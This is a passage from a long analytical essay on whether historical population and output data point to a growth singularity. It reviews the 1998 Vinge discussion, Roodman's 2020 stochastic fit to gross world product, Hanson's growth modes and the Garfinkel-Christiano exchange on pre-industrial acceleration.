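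Hanson also argued that faster calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but needn't make it grow faster afterward. He accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, but this would have been happening for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend. Hanson thus kept the idea of long-run acceleration while doubting Vinge's sudden break, though in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) he had already described the acceleration as a series of separate exponential periods.

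Max More, another commenter, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments, raise money and persuade slower people and companies to cooperate. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, and he expected similar delays with smarter machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what the word "singularity" included, noting that very rapid change, superhuman intelligence and unpredictability might each occur without the others. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) records Vinge's answer. He reduced his position to two statements: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. Speed was no longer part of the definition. He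 still thought a very fast transition was the most likely outcome, but he ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up trying to focus the debate and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most enthusiastic participant, had published an argument that included an actual infinity. It followed the same steps as Solomonoff's example, in which computers take over the research that makes them faster. Hanson replied that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match.

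Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario wasn't plausible as it stood, because nothing justified extending the same doubling time forever. He wrote that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and he thought the real process would be faster because machines would become smarter as well as quicker. His confidence did not come from historical growth rates. He believed that he could build a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project.

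### Three schools, none of them about population

Nine years later Yudkowsky sorted the field into three schools. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each a moderate "core" claim and a "strong" one.

| School | Advocates he named | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler | Technology feeds on itself, so the past is a poor guide to the pace of change | Progress follows smooth curves, so the arrival of new technologies is predictable |
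| Event Horizon | Vinge | Minds smarter than people will make the future very strange | That future is completely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The feedback runs away and quickly produces superintelligence |

Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the three schools into "Singularity paste". The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that the future is predictable and that such machines won't speed up progress.

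None of them includes population or infinity. Even his strong version of the intelligence explosion ends at physical limits. When someone asked him, after a talk, about progress becoming infinite in a finite time, he was incredulous, according to *singularity as phase transition*. His list also omits the researchers who were still fitting singular curves to history that decade.

### The people who kept the curve

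In 2001, Johansen and Sornette responded to the slowdown in population growth by changing both the data and the formula. They added financial data and estimates of world output, which Roodman traces to a million-year series compiled by the economist Brad De Long in 1998. They also let the growth curve oscillate, with waves that become more frequent as the singular date approaches. Sandberg lists their physical analogies, which include materials about to break. Their date was 2052, about 25 years later than the date in the doomsday paper. They thought it would mark the irreversible end of the present era, and that new technology of the familiar kind could not prevent this because innovation drove the curve toward its singularity.

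A good fit is weaker evidence when the curve includes oscillations, because such a curve has more adjustable numbers than a simple hyperbola and can fit a slowdown as one of its waves. Roodman also notes that the papers in this tradition don't describe their methods precisely and apparently don't calculate standard errors.

The Russian researcher Andrey Korotayev kept the hyperbola and gave it a mechanism. In the version that Sandberg describes, technology T determines how many people the world can support, and population N grows toward that limit:

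dN/dt = a·(b·T − N)·N

dT/dt = c·N·T

The second equation is Kremer's rule that more people produce faster technical progress. When population stays close to its limit, both population and technology grow hyperbolically. The model describes the era before the slowdown, so *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, which Korotayev wrote with Artemy Malkov, stops in 1973. Sandberg reports that the systems theorist Francis Heylighen explained the years since then much as Galor and Weil did. In his account, families invest more in fewer children, so technology can keep driving growth in the model when population no longer does. But in that case income per person should have accelerated, which did not happen.

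Korotayev and his colleagues later fitted hyperbolas to technology itself. In *Dynamics of Technological Growth Rate and the Forthcoming Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev report that a hyperbola describes the growth rate of technology over 40,000 years with an R² of 0.99. Others used lists of turning points in the history of the universe and of life, from the origin of the Milky Way to the emergence of democracy. For two such lists, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, give the number of turning points per year in year t as 2.054/(2029 − t) and 1.886/(2027 − t).

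Both formulas imply that milestones were about 14 years apart in 2000. By the start of 2026, the gap should have shrunk to a year and a half on the first list and six months on the second. Events comparable to the Cambrian explosion have not happened that often.

Sibani and Rasmussen (2020), in *Human wealth evolution*, studied income per person using eight centuries of data for Britain, France and Sweden. In their model, the growth rate of income rises with income because a richer society spends more on communication, which lets people cooperate more. They also asked how early a scholar could have estimated the singular date, when the fitted trend becomes infinite. British data up to 1750 were enough for a reasonable estimate, but the French and Swedish data had to run to 1950 or later. The fitted trend overshoots recent incomes, as they acknowledge, and the singular date for Sweden has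 already passed.

Sandberg collected two more examples. Gerald Hawkins used five data points to write a formula for the dates of "mindsteps", his term for fundamental shifts in human thinking. Nottale and colleagues fitted an accelerating pattern to the main economic crises of Western civilization.

| Study | Data | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Johansen and Sornette | World population, output and financial data | 2052 |
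| Sibani and Rasmussen | Income per person in Sweden, the UK and France | 2023, 2026 and 2045 |
| Milestone formulas in Bellina and colleagues | Two lists of turning points | 2027 and 2029 |
| Hawkins | Five "mindsteps" | 2053 |
| Nottale and colleagues | Economic crises | about 2080 |

### Were the milestones chosen to fit?

The physicist Theodore Modis used milestones to argue against a singularity. He collected them from various sources and assumed that a milestone had added more to the world's complexity the sooner the next one followed. A logistic curve, or S-curve, fitted best, with the present near its midpoint. If he was right, change was about as fast as it would ever be, and would soon slow down.

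Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. In what Sandberg calls a "spirited response", Modis questioned Kurzweil's method in 2006, along with whether the data points were independent and whether technology was accelerating at all.

Milestones can hardly settle this dispute. A logistic curve begins as an exponential, and at its midpoint it is half as high as the exponential would be. Telling the two apart would therefore require measuring complexity to well within a factor of two, but Modis's figures rest on an assumption about what a gap between events means. Other studies that Sandberg reviewed found earlier signs of a slowdown. D. J. LePoire's curve for discoveries in physics has its midpoint in 1925, and Robert Aunger found that the gaps between major transitions stopped shrinking about a century ago.

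Sandberg thought such lists were easy to bias, deliberately or not. More information survives about recent times, recent events seem more dramatic, and people who expect a singularity are more likely to look for one. These biases alone could produce a hyperbola. If a historian chooses events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago, because historical detail decreases with age in roughly this way, each gap is half as long as the one before, and the gaps shrink to zero at the time of writing. The two formulas in Bellina and colleagues nearly follow this pattern, with about 1.4 and 1.3 events for every halving of the time left before their singular dates. Those dates lie within a few decades of the lists' publication.

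The lists lead to similar curves although they include different events. Bellina and colleagues take this as a sign of a similar underlying process. But the people who compiled the lists were all looking back from the same point in time, so they could also have shared the same bias.

Bellina and colleagues criticize Korotayev for treating the population curve and the milestone curve as products of one process. In the population formula, the number of people becomes infinite as 1/(time left), whereas in the milestone formula the rate of new events does, and their total number grows only logarithmically. They explain the milestones by recombination, since each new element can combine with all the existing ones. In their model, each milestone raises the rate of further milestones by 67% on one list and 84% on the other. They add that milestones arrive one at a time, and that a model that advances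 in separate steps never reaches infinity at a finite date. The singular date appears only when they replace the steps with a smooth curve.

In 2005, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, counted innovations instead of measuring the gaps between them. He took more than 7,000 from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then declined. American patents per person peaked in 1915.

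Huebner's result counts against Kremer's assumption that each person's chance of inventing something stays constant. It is weaker evidence against the claim that technology accelerates, because world population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so total innovation could have risen while the rate per person fell. Huebner also used a list of events that someone else had chosen. Kurzweil objected that the choice was arbitrary, but the same objection applies to Kurzweil's own milestones.

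### Did anyone change their mind?

Chislenko is the only participant in the 1998 discussion who described losing such a belief. He wrote that his favourite indicators had changed several times in 25 years, and that he no longer expected a single point after which development would speed up infinitely. In his account, people first watched the population explosion, which followed a hyperbolic "law" for a time. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to the expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is growing fastest, and he expected interest in computing power to fade too.

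Sandberg drew a milder lesson from population in the same discussion. He noted that most models projected the population would level off at around 11 billion. He concluded that a growth process can change character, but he still expected technology to accelerate for at least a few decades.

Chislenko's history fits the order in which the topics became popular, but it doesn't show that disappointed believers in the population curve became believers in smarter machines. Good described the intelligence explosion in the mid-1960s, before anyone could have known that population growth was peaking. Vinge and Yudkowsky based their expectations on computers and intelligence, and Kurzweil explicitly rejected infinite growth. The written record is too thin to show whether the population slowdown influenced them. De Long, whose million-year series would have been the obvious link between the two topics,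 was among the 21 people who received Hanson's invitation and did not comment.

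## Does a modern statistical fit of the long record still point to a singularity?

A modern fit still points to a singularity when it covers output instead of population. In 2020, Roodman estimated that gross world product (GWP) would reach infinity in 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Johansen and Sornette had fitted world output two decades earlier. Roodman posted his paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but the estimate still dates from 2020 and uses data that end in 2019. He published his method, data and code, so others can check where his equation matches the record and where it doesn't.

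Roodman wanted an outside view, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, setting aside the details of the present one. The inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. Roodman wanted to see how a forecast from the long record would differ from that one, not to replace it.

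### From population to output

Roodman chose GWP because he thought output indicated a society's capacity to innovate better than population did. Output also suits the growth equation better, because the equation assumes that a quantity contributes to its own growth, and societies spend part of their output on tools, schooling, research and raising children.

For most of history, the choice between population and GWP makes little difference. In Roodman's series, population grows 260-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while income per person less than doubles. From 1820 to 2019, population grows sevenfold and income per person almost fourteenfold. The early part of the GWP record is therefore mostly the population record that Kremer used, multiplied by a nearly constant income.

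Roodman started his fit at 10,000 BCE partly because earlier figures involve even more guesswork. He also doubted that one equation could cover the time before language, when a new technique may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants.

### Letting accidents have consequences

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to population estimates and treated each estimate's distance from the curve as an error with no effect on later population. If a plague pushes population below the curve in one century, the curve's prediction for the next century does not change.

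In an economy that follows the growth equation, a plague would affect output for much longer. Suppose that B, the scale effect, is 0.55 and output is 1,000 years from becoming infinite. If a plague halves output, the growth rate falls by about a third, and output becomes infinite some 460 years later than it otherwise would have.

Kremer's regressions partly addressed this problem by explaining growth in each period from the population at its start. But they added one random error per period, regardless of its length. The first two figures in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine, so a shock early in the first interval has far more time to affect later growth within that interval.

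Roodman instead let a small random shock strike at every instant:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

Y is GWP, and s·Y^(1+B) is the growth equation used since 1960. The constant δ allows for steady decay, such as lost skills and worn-out tools. The last term is random: dW is a shock independent of all earlier ones, and σ sets its strength. Dividing by Y shows that the growth rate equals a part that rises with the size of the economy, minus a constant rate of decay, plus or minus a random shock.

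This kind of mathematics comes from finance, where economists use it to model share prices and interest rates. Roodman tested his method on simulated histories in which he knew the true B. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. He acknowledged that his method was bound to do better, since the simulated histories followed his equation.

He chose the form of the random term so that he could calculate probabilities exactly, and he warned that it might misstate the size of the shocks. It probably does, because his estimates imply a typical annual shock of about 10 percentage points at the 2019 level of output, while annual growth in his own data has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950.

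### The estimates

| Data | Scale effect B (standard error) | Median infinite date (standard error in years) |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| GWP since one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
| GWP since one million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
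| Population since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |

Roodman "mildly" preferred the first row because annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse. The equation cannot represent these swings, and they may make B look too small. The argument is reasonable, but choosing between annual and ten-yearly figures moves the date by 26 years, far more than the standard error of eight years.

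In every row B is well above zero, and a statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth for both GWP and population. The evidence for acceleration over the whole period is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular singularity date.

The preferred fit also reproduces the general shape of the historical GWP record. Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories starting from the GWP of 10,000 BCE, and the actual series stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. He had fitted the equation's constants to the same series, so this is weaker support than it seems. Individual simulations vary enormously. In a plot of twenty, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE.

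The fit that starts a million years ago implies that about 98% of histories beginning then never take off. Roodman offered two explanations for this odd result. Either humanity was very lucky, and only a lucky species could be around to write the paper, or the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

For population, Roodman's B is about half Kremer's value of 1.03, and the singularity date is almost 150 years later than in the doomsday paper. Yakovenko, whose hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, treated the recent slowdown as the end of the pattern, but in Roodman's equation it can only be bad luck.

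Roodman also used his B for GWP to estimate how much harder research becomes as technology improves. Over 12,000 years, each 1% of progress made the next 1% about 0.8% harder to achieve, compared with the 4% he found for the United States since 1930. The long-run figure assumes that output generates all the inputs to production, including people. Either research has become much harder in the last century, or something else that was growing at the time, such as schooling, lowered the long-run figure.

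### Do errors in the ancient figures matter?

Roodman gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. He then tested how the results would change if historians had consistently guessed too high or too low, using published error margins that run from 100% in 10,000 BCE to 1% in 2000. Reducing every figure in line with its margin, which divides the earliest by 2.7, lowers B to 0.49 and moves the date to 2050. Raising every figure in the same way gives a B of 0.62 and a date of 2043.

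Replacing Roodman's income estimates with De Long's made more difference. De Long's series stops in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off there for comparison. The fit then put the singularity in 2031 with Roodman's data and in 2022, which has passed, with De Long's.

The checks show that the result would hardly change if estimates of ancient output were generally too high or too low. They are less informative about errors in the timing of that output, which matter more for determining whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few separate jumps.

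The comparison with De Long also shows that recent data push the projected singularity later. With figures up to 2000, Roodman's series put infinity 31 years ahead, in 2031. With figures up to 2019, it put infinity 28 years ahead, in 2047.

### Too slow for one century, too fast for the next

Roodman tested whether growth had departed from its earlier pattern by refitting the equation at each date using only earlier data, then simulating the next value. GWP was at the 95th percentile of the simulations in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. All four observations from 1990 on were low. When he fitted the equation to the full record instead, each observation after 1960 ranked lower among the simulations than the one before.

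If the equation were right, high and low shocks to growth would follow each other at random. The shocks instead came in runs, first a century of unusually fast growth and later several decades of unusually slow growth. Roodman's test gives a 0.7% probability that independent shocks would produce such a pattern.

The table below uses his preferred estimates without shocks or decay. The second column gives the growth rate the equation assigns to an economy of that size, and the last column gives the date at which the economy would become infinite from that point.

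| Year | Growth from the equation | Actual annual growth until the next row | Infinite date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2141 |
| 1870 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 2125 |
| 1913 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2068 |
| 1960 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 2044 |
| 1980 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2032 |
| 2000 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 2037 |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 2040 |
| 2019 | 7.1% | – | 2044 |

Until about 1980 the economy grew faster than the equation predicted, and the predicted date of infinite output moved more than a century earlier. Since then it has moved later. (The last date is three years earlier than Roodman's 2047 because shocks delay the median history slightly.) The blog post *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, written for people who forecast transformative AI (TAI), found a similar pattern in successive fits. For most of the twentieth century the fits gave dates in the first half of the twenty-first, but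 in recent decades the date has kept moving later.

The doubling-time rule implies that the most recent doubling should have taken about 13 years if B is 0.55 and 28 years remain. It took 19, from 2000 to 2019. This calculation also ignores shocks and decay, and a run of bad luck could account for some of the difference.

The equation bases growth only on the size of the economy, not on its recent growth rate. Its forecast from 2019 therefore starts at 7% a year, about twice the actual rate. If the forecast started instead at 3.6%, the growth rate of the 2010s, with the same B, GWP would become infinite in about 2070. Growth since 2019 has not closed the gap. On a smooth path to infinity in 2047, GWP would be 68% larger in 2026 than in 2019, but at 3.7% a year, its average growth rate from 2000 to 2019, it would be only 29% larger.

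Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), which builds on Roodman's work, notes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. In Roodman's equation, by contrast, the growth rate rises sixfold between 1913 and 2019.

### What Roodman made of the infinity

Roodman did not expect infinite output. He thought that as growth sped up, factors his equations leave out would become important, including the delay before inventions spread and the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. People would also change their behaviour, for instance by consuming more and investing less, whereas his equations fix the share of output that goes to each use.

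He simulated an economy to explore the limits of nature. In it, technology, machines, skills and population all grow out of output. He added natural resources that renew themselves by 0.1% a year and that production uses up. The slow build-up of resources made the explosion come about a thousand years earlier. Then production consumed them faster than they could recover, and output fell to almost nothing.

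In an earlier pair of simulations, without the resource limit, he started one economy with 0.3% more technology, machines and skills than the other. That economy stagnated for centuries and then grew explosively around 1800, while the other declined and never recovered.

Roodman concluded from such results that the human economy is unstable. If each input depends on output and output depends on each input, growth hardly ever settles at a steady positive rate and tends to spiral upward or downward. He therefore considered stable models of long-run development unrealistic. He read the infinity as a sign that the future could bring an economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, or a collapse, or some mixture of the two.

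### Can a trend outlast its cause?

Roodman's best defence of extrapolation is that growth has stalled before. In his data, GWP rose by only 5% between the years 200 and 600, whereas his equation without shocks predicts that it would have more than doubled. Anyone who concluded in 600 that the acceleration had ended would have been wrong. He also thought that calling the recent period a complete break with the past requires a reason.

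Economic growth fell short of the equation's prediction by about 1.2 doublings between the years 200 and 600, and by about 1.7 between 1980 and 2019. The second shortfall is larger, but not by enough to rule out another pause. It also followed a long period of growth well above the equation's rate.

But the recent slowdown has an identifiable cause. Since the demographic transition, higher output has no longer led to a larger population, which breaks one link in the feedback loop between people and ideas. Roodman's single equation cannot represent this change because output is its only variable. Its parameter B measures the average strength of the whole loop over 12,000 years, when the loop was mostly intact.

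The United Nations expects the world population to peak in the 2080s, but his fitted equation makes it infinite in 2175 and puts the probability that it never becomes infinite below one in 10^82. For GWP, that probability is about one in 10^69. Both probabilities assume that B is constant and positive, so they don't measure how likely an explosion is in the real world. Under that assumption, an economy or population of today's size can hardly avoid infinity.

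Output is a less clear-cut case, because it can grow without more people. Higher output still leads to more machines, schooling and research, which could in principle sustain an acceleration by themselves. With the values Roodman used for illustration, this feedback would be strong enough even if the population stayed constant. But it is too weak if research is getting harder as fast as his 4% figure for the United States implies. Growth over the last forty years also shows no sign of acceleration.

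Much the same applies to his conclusion about instability. He derived it for an economy in which every input depends on output. In the same paper he showed that steady growth becomes possible once some important input changes independently of output, as population now largely does. The risk of collapse remains, since an economy can exhaust its resources at any rate of population growth. But without the link from output to population, explosive growth would require research to be easier than the American figure suggests.

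The estimate of 0.55 is still useful as a measure of how strongly growth fed on itself when higher output led to larger populations. If something else took over the role of additional people, 0.55 would be a rough first guess at how quickly growth might accelerate. The date of 2047 is not useful in this way, because it assumes that the feedback between output and population was still operating in 2019.

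## Did growth accelerate steadily or in a few separate jumps?

Growth was faster than Roodman's equation predicts for about a century after 1820, and has been slower than it predicts since the 1980s. A smooth curve would make errors like these if growth had jumped from one rate to another and then stayed there. The arrival of farming and of industry are the obvious candidates for such jumps. Distinguishing steady acceleration from separate jumps requires knowing how fast the population grew in the thousands of years between farming and industry, and the figures for that period are mostly guesses.

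### Where the ancient figures come from

Most long population series, including Kremer's, derive from the 1978 *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) traced the sources of these series. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on the atlas for the centuries before 1500. The population figures in HYDE 3.2, a database of historical population and land use, are nearly identical to the atlas's until the mid-twentieth century. McEvedy and Jones relied on older work, especially a 1948 book on medieval Britain.

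Agreement between the series is therefore weak evidence that they are right. De Long (1998) found in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* that almost all of them were close together, but warned that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct". The one outlier, for about 5000 BCE, was eight times as high as the rest.

Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones made their population estimates. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones admitted that for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century there was "really nothing on which to base any calculations", but they gave figures anyway. Their estimates for Burma start in 400 BCE, although their data were a count of houses from 1783 and censuses from 1871 onward. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population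 in every year before 1900. According to Newberry, they based their estimates for the world before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of present-day gorillas.

McEvedy and Jones also tended to infer a region's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, so their figures are poor evidence about that economy. They defended their world total for the year 1 by saying it fitted the "exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted, so using their figures to test whether ancient growth was exponential is partly circular.

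The output figures add little to the population figures. De Long multiplied Kremer's population by an income per person that he inferred from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each additional percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person, and he assumed that this was also true earlier. One of his series puts income per person at $494 in the year 1000 and $331 in 1300, only because Kremer's population stopped growing in between. The series contains no measurements of output before 1820. Maddison's alternative, that income was constant and near subsistence before 1500, is also an assumption.

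De Long's preferred series includes an additional fourfold rise in income since 1800, because about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist then. He called the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary and published a version without it.

### What if the figure for the year 1 is wrong?

*Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017), which describes HYDE 3.2, puts the uncertainty in world population at 25% for 1700, 50% for 850, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE. These margins are partly expert judgement, and the paper also gives a set twice as wide.

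The 75% is enough to change the conclusion. Suppose Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1500 (425 million) are right, and only his figure for the year 1 is in doubt.

| Population in year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Annual growth, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million (75% lower) | 0.024% | 0.154% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million (36% higher) | 0.041% | 0.041% |
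| 298 million (75% higher) | 0.043% | 0.024% |

Within the stated margin, growth after the year 1 could have been anywhere from a little over half as fast as before to more than six times as fast. If the true figure was 231 million, average growth did not accelerate between the two periods. No plausible error could eliminate the acceleration after 1700, when growth rose from a fraction of a percent a year to 2%.

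### Hanson's three modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) replaced the single curve with a few "growth modes", long periods that each have their own typical doubling time. Hanson used De Long's preferred output series but discarded its pre-10,000 BCE population figures, which came from Deevey, as old speculation. His replacements start with about 10,000 people two million years ago.

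The simplest version adds exponentials together. If a large hunting economy grows slowly and a tiny farming economy grows fast, total output grows at the hunting rate until the farming economy becomes the larger of the two, and at the farming rate afterward. With four exponentials, Hanson's average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period in history and seemed to serve only to make the transition to industry gradual.

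Hanson therefore dropped that term and combined the other modes with a formula from production theory:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. A higher value makes the switch more sudden, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson attributed the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

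| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the larger part | Speed compared with the previous mode | Doublings of output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

The good fit is less impressive than it looks because both versions have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has only two or three. The estimated speed of the industrial mode also depends on De Long's adjustment for new goods. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century with the adjustment and 19-fold without it.

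Since Hanson published his preferred version, growth has also been slower than it predicts. When the two modes are equal, the formula makes the economy grow at the average of their rates, which is about 5.5% a year in 2020. World output grew by 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. The new-goods adjustment added about 0.7 percentage points a year between 1950 and 2000, and a similar addition would still leave recent growth well below 5.5%. The recent slowdown therefore counts against Hanson's model of separate jumps as well as Roodman's curve.

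A fit to the whole record will find a positive scale effect whether growth accelerated steadily or in separate jumps. In Hanson's table, output doubles about eight times during each of the first two growth modes, and the doubling time then halves seven or eight times in the move to the next mode. A smooth curve with a scale effect of about 0.9 would produce nearly the same fall in doubling time over the same growth in output.

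### From two jumps to a forecast

To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes had differed from their predecessors. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, so shortening it by the factors seen in the earlier transitions, 246 and 144, gives 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his example, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson is more cautious, writing only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days, within the next century.

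The timing of the next growth mode was harder to predict. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of total output as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got later dates, 2067 and 2075, by instead counting the doublings of each mode's own term in the formula.

Two transitions provide only two ratios, far too few to show how much such ratios vary. Hanson added a third by comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. That gives a next doubling time of 2.1 weeks, but he acknowledged that brain size is not output. The three results also no longer agree in his four-term version, where the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. The doubling time for hunting depends mainly on three population estimates spread over two million years.

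His earlier forecasts show how much the answer depends on the method. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay dated 1 June, expected very fast growth in about a century and a half. He derived this from saving and investment, without any growth modes. Write σ for the share of capital that people use to create more capital, divided by the share of the returns that investors get to keep. With the values Hanson chose, income per person grows at

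(3%·σ − n)/(1 − σ)

where n is population growth. As σ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and growth shoots up. Hanson estimated that σ had risen from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and extended the trend to about 100% near 2150. The 1750 estimate used data from two countries.

Four days later, in a post announcing his work on growth modes, Hanson wrote that a faster mode might arrive within about 50 years and double the economy in anywhere from one month to four years. The two forecasts are a century apart because they extend different trends, both based on little data.

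### Was growth accelerating before industry?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a review by Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI risks and governance, examined Kremer's claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. Garfinkel focused on the period before the industrial revolution, because everyone agrees that growth rose during the revolution itself. If the population had stood still until 1700 and then grown by 2% a year, a regression over the whole period would find that growth increased with population size, even though the growth rate had changed only once.

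Garfinkel started with the population estimates for 10,000 BCE and added later ones step by step, estimating the scale effect each time. The effect was not significantly above 0 until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the effect was significant for most of the period, but this was mostly due to the interval from 10,000 to 5,000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, the effect was insignificant until roughly the industrial revolution.

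He gave these results little weight because the data are so poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. McEvedy and Jones also preferred an exponential curve, which may have tilted the result towards steady growth.

Garfinkel then looked at archaeological estimates of how regional populations changed. Researchers make these by counting the human remains, charcoal and other deposits that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period, and correcting for the loss of older material. Most of the graphs he found show a large surge within a few thousand years, followed by level or falling numbers. Archaeologists often attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming. Average growth in the millennia that contain the surges was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This is weak evidence against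 a steady acceleration. Garfinkel based it on published graphs without doing his own statistics, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that such data could not help settle the question.

Garfinkel had also considered genetic studies. According to Newberry, one of them found that farming made populations grow five times as fast as hunter-gatherer populations had in earlier expansions. A commenter objected that such studies measure "effective" population size, which depends on genetic diversity. If one tribe wipes out another and multiplies, the number of people rises while diversity falls. Garfinkel agreed that the genetic data probably couldn't show trends in total population.

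He concluded that there was very little empirical support for a long hyperbolic trend, and that a single change around the industrial revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. He leaned toward the single change, mostly because of the work of economic historians. Before industry, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much each person could produce. China's growth over many centuries seems to have come more from new crops, drained marshes and wider markets than from better machines. Institutions can also slow growth or allow it to speed up. For much of its history South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, and it had no advantage in size that could explain the difference.

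Garfinkel also pointed out that Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people and similarly advanced technology, produced very few. But this is stronger evidence against applying Kremer's model to separate countries than against a worldwide trend.

### Noise removes evidence on both sides

In a reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. Dropping them removes one piece of support for steady acceleration, but also one of the main objections to it, that growth in those centuries was slower than a smooth curve predicts. The remaining data show very slow growth before farming, faster growth after it, and a clear acceleration since 1500, the only period for which Garfinkel considered the data at all reliable. Christiano thought that three exponentials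 fitted this last period terribly, and that a smooth but noisy curve was the better starting assumption because it has fewer adjustable numbers.

He supported this by calculating that if the population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have been slower before the year 1. But the argument depends on the fivefold figure. If the population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, which Christiano acknowledged was possible, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100. The increase in Kremer's data is 42-fold, so errors in the early figures could account for the difference.

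He did not find the radiocarbon graphs persuasive either. The surges come at different dates in different regions, and he had found that simulations of smooth but noisy growth often look like two separate curves joined together.

Garfinkel answered that growth since 1500 can't show whether the acceleration was steady, because growth would also rise each century during a single transition that lasted a few centuries. Countries industrialized at different times, so even a sudden jump would look gradual in the world total. The potato and maize also reached Europe and China from the Americas at the start of this period, and probably caused much of the population surge. He conceded that coal could not explain the faster growth between 1500 and 1800, since it mattered little before the nineteenth century. This weakens the version of his argument that relies on fossil fuels, but not the broader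 idea of a single transition.

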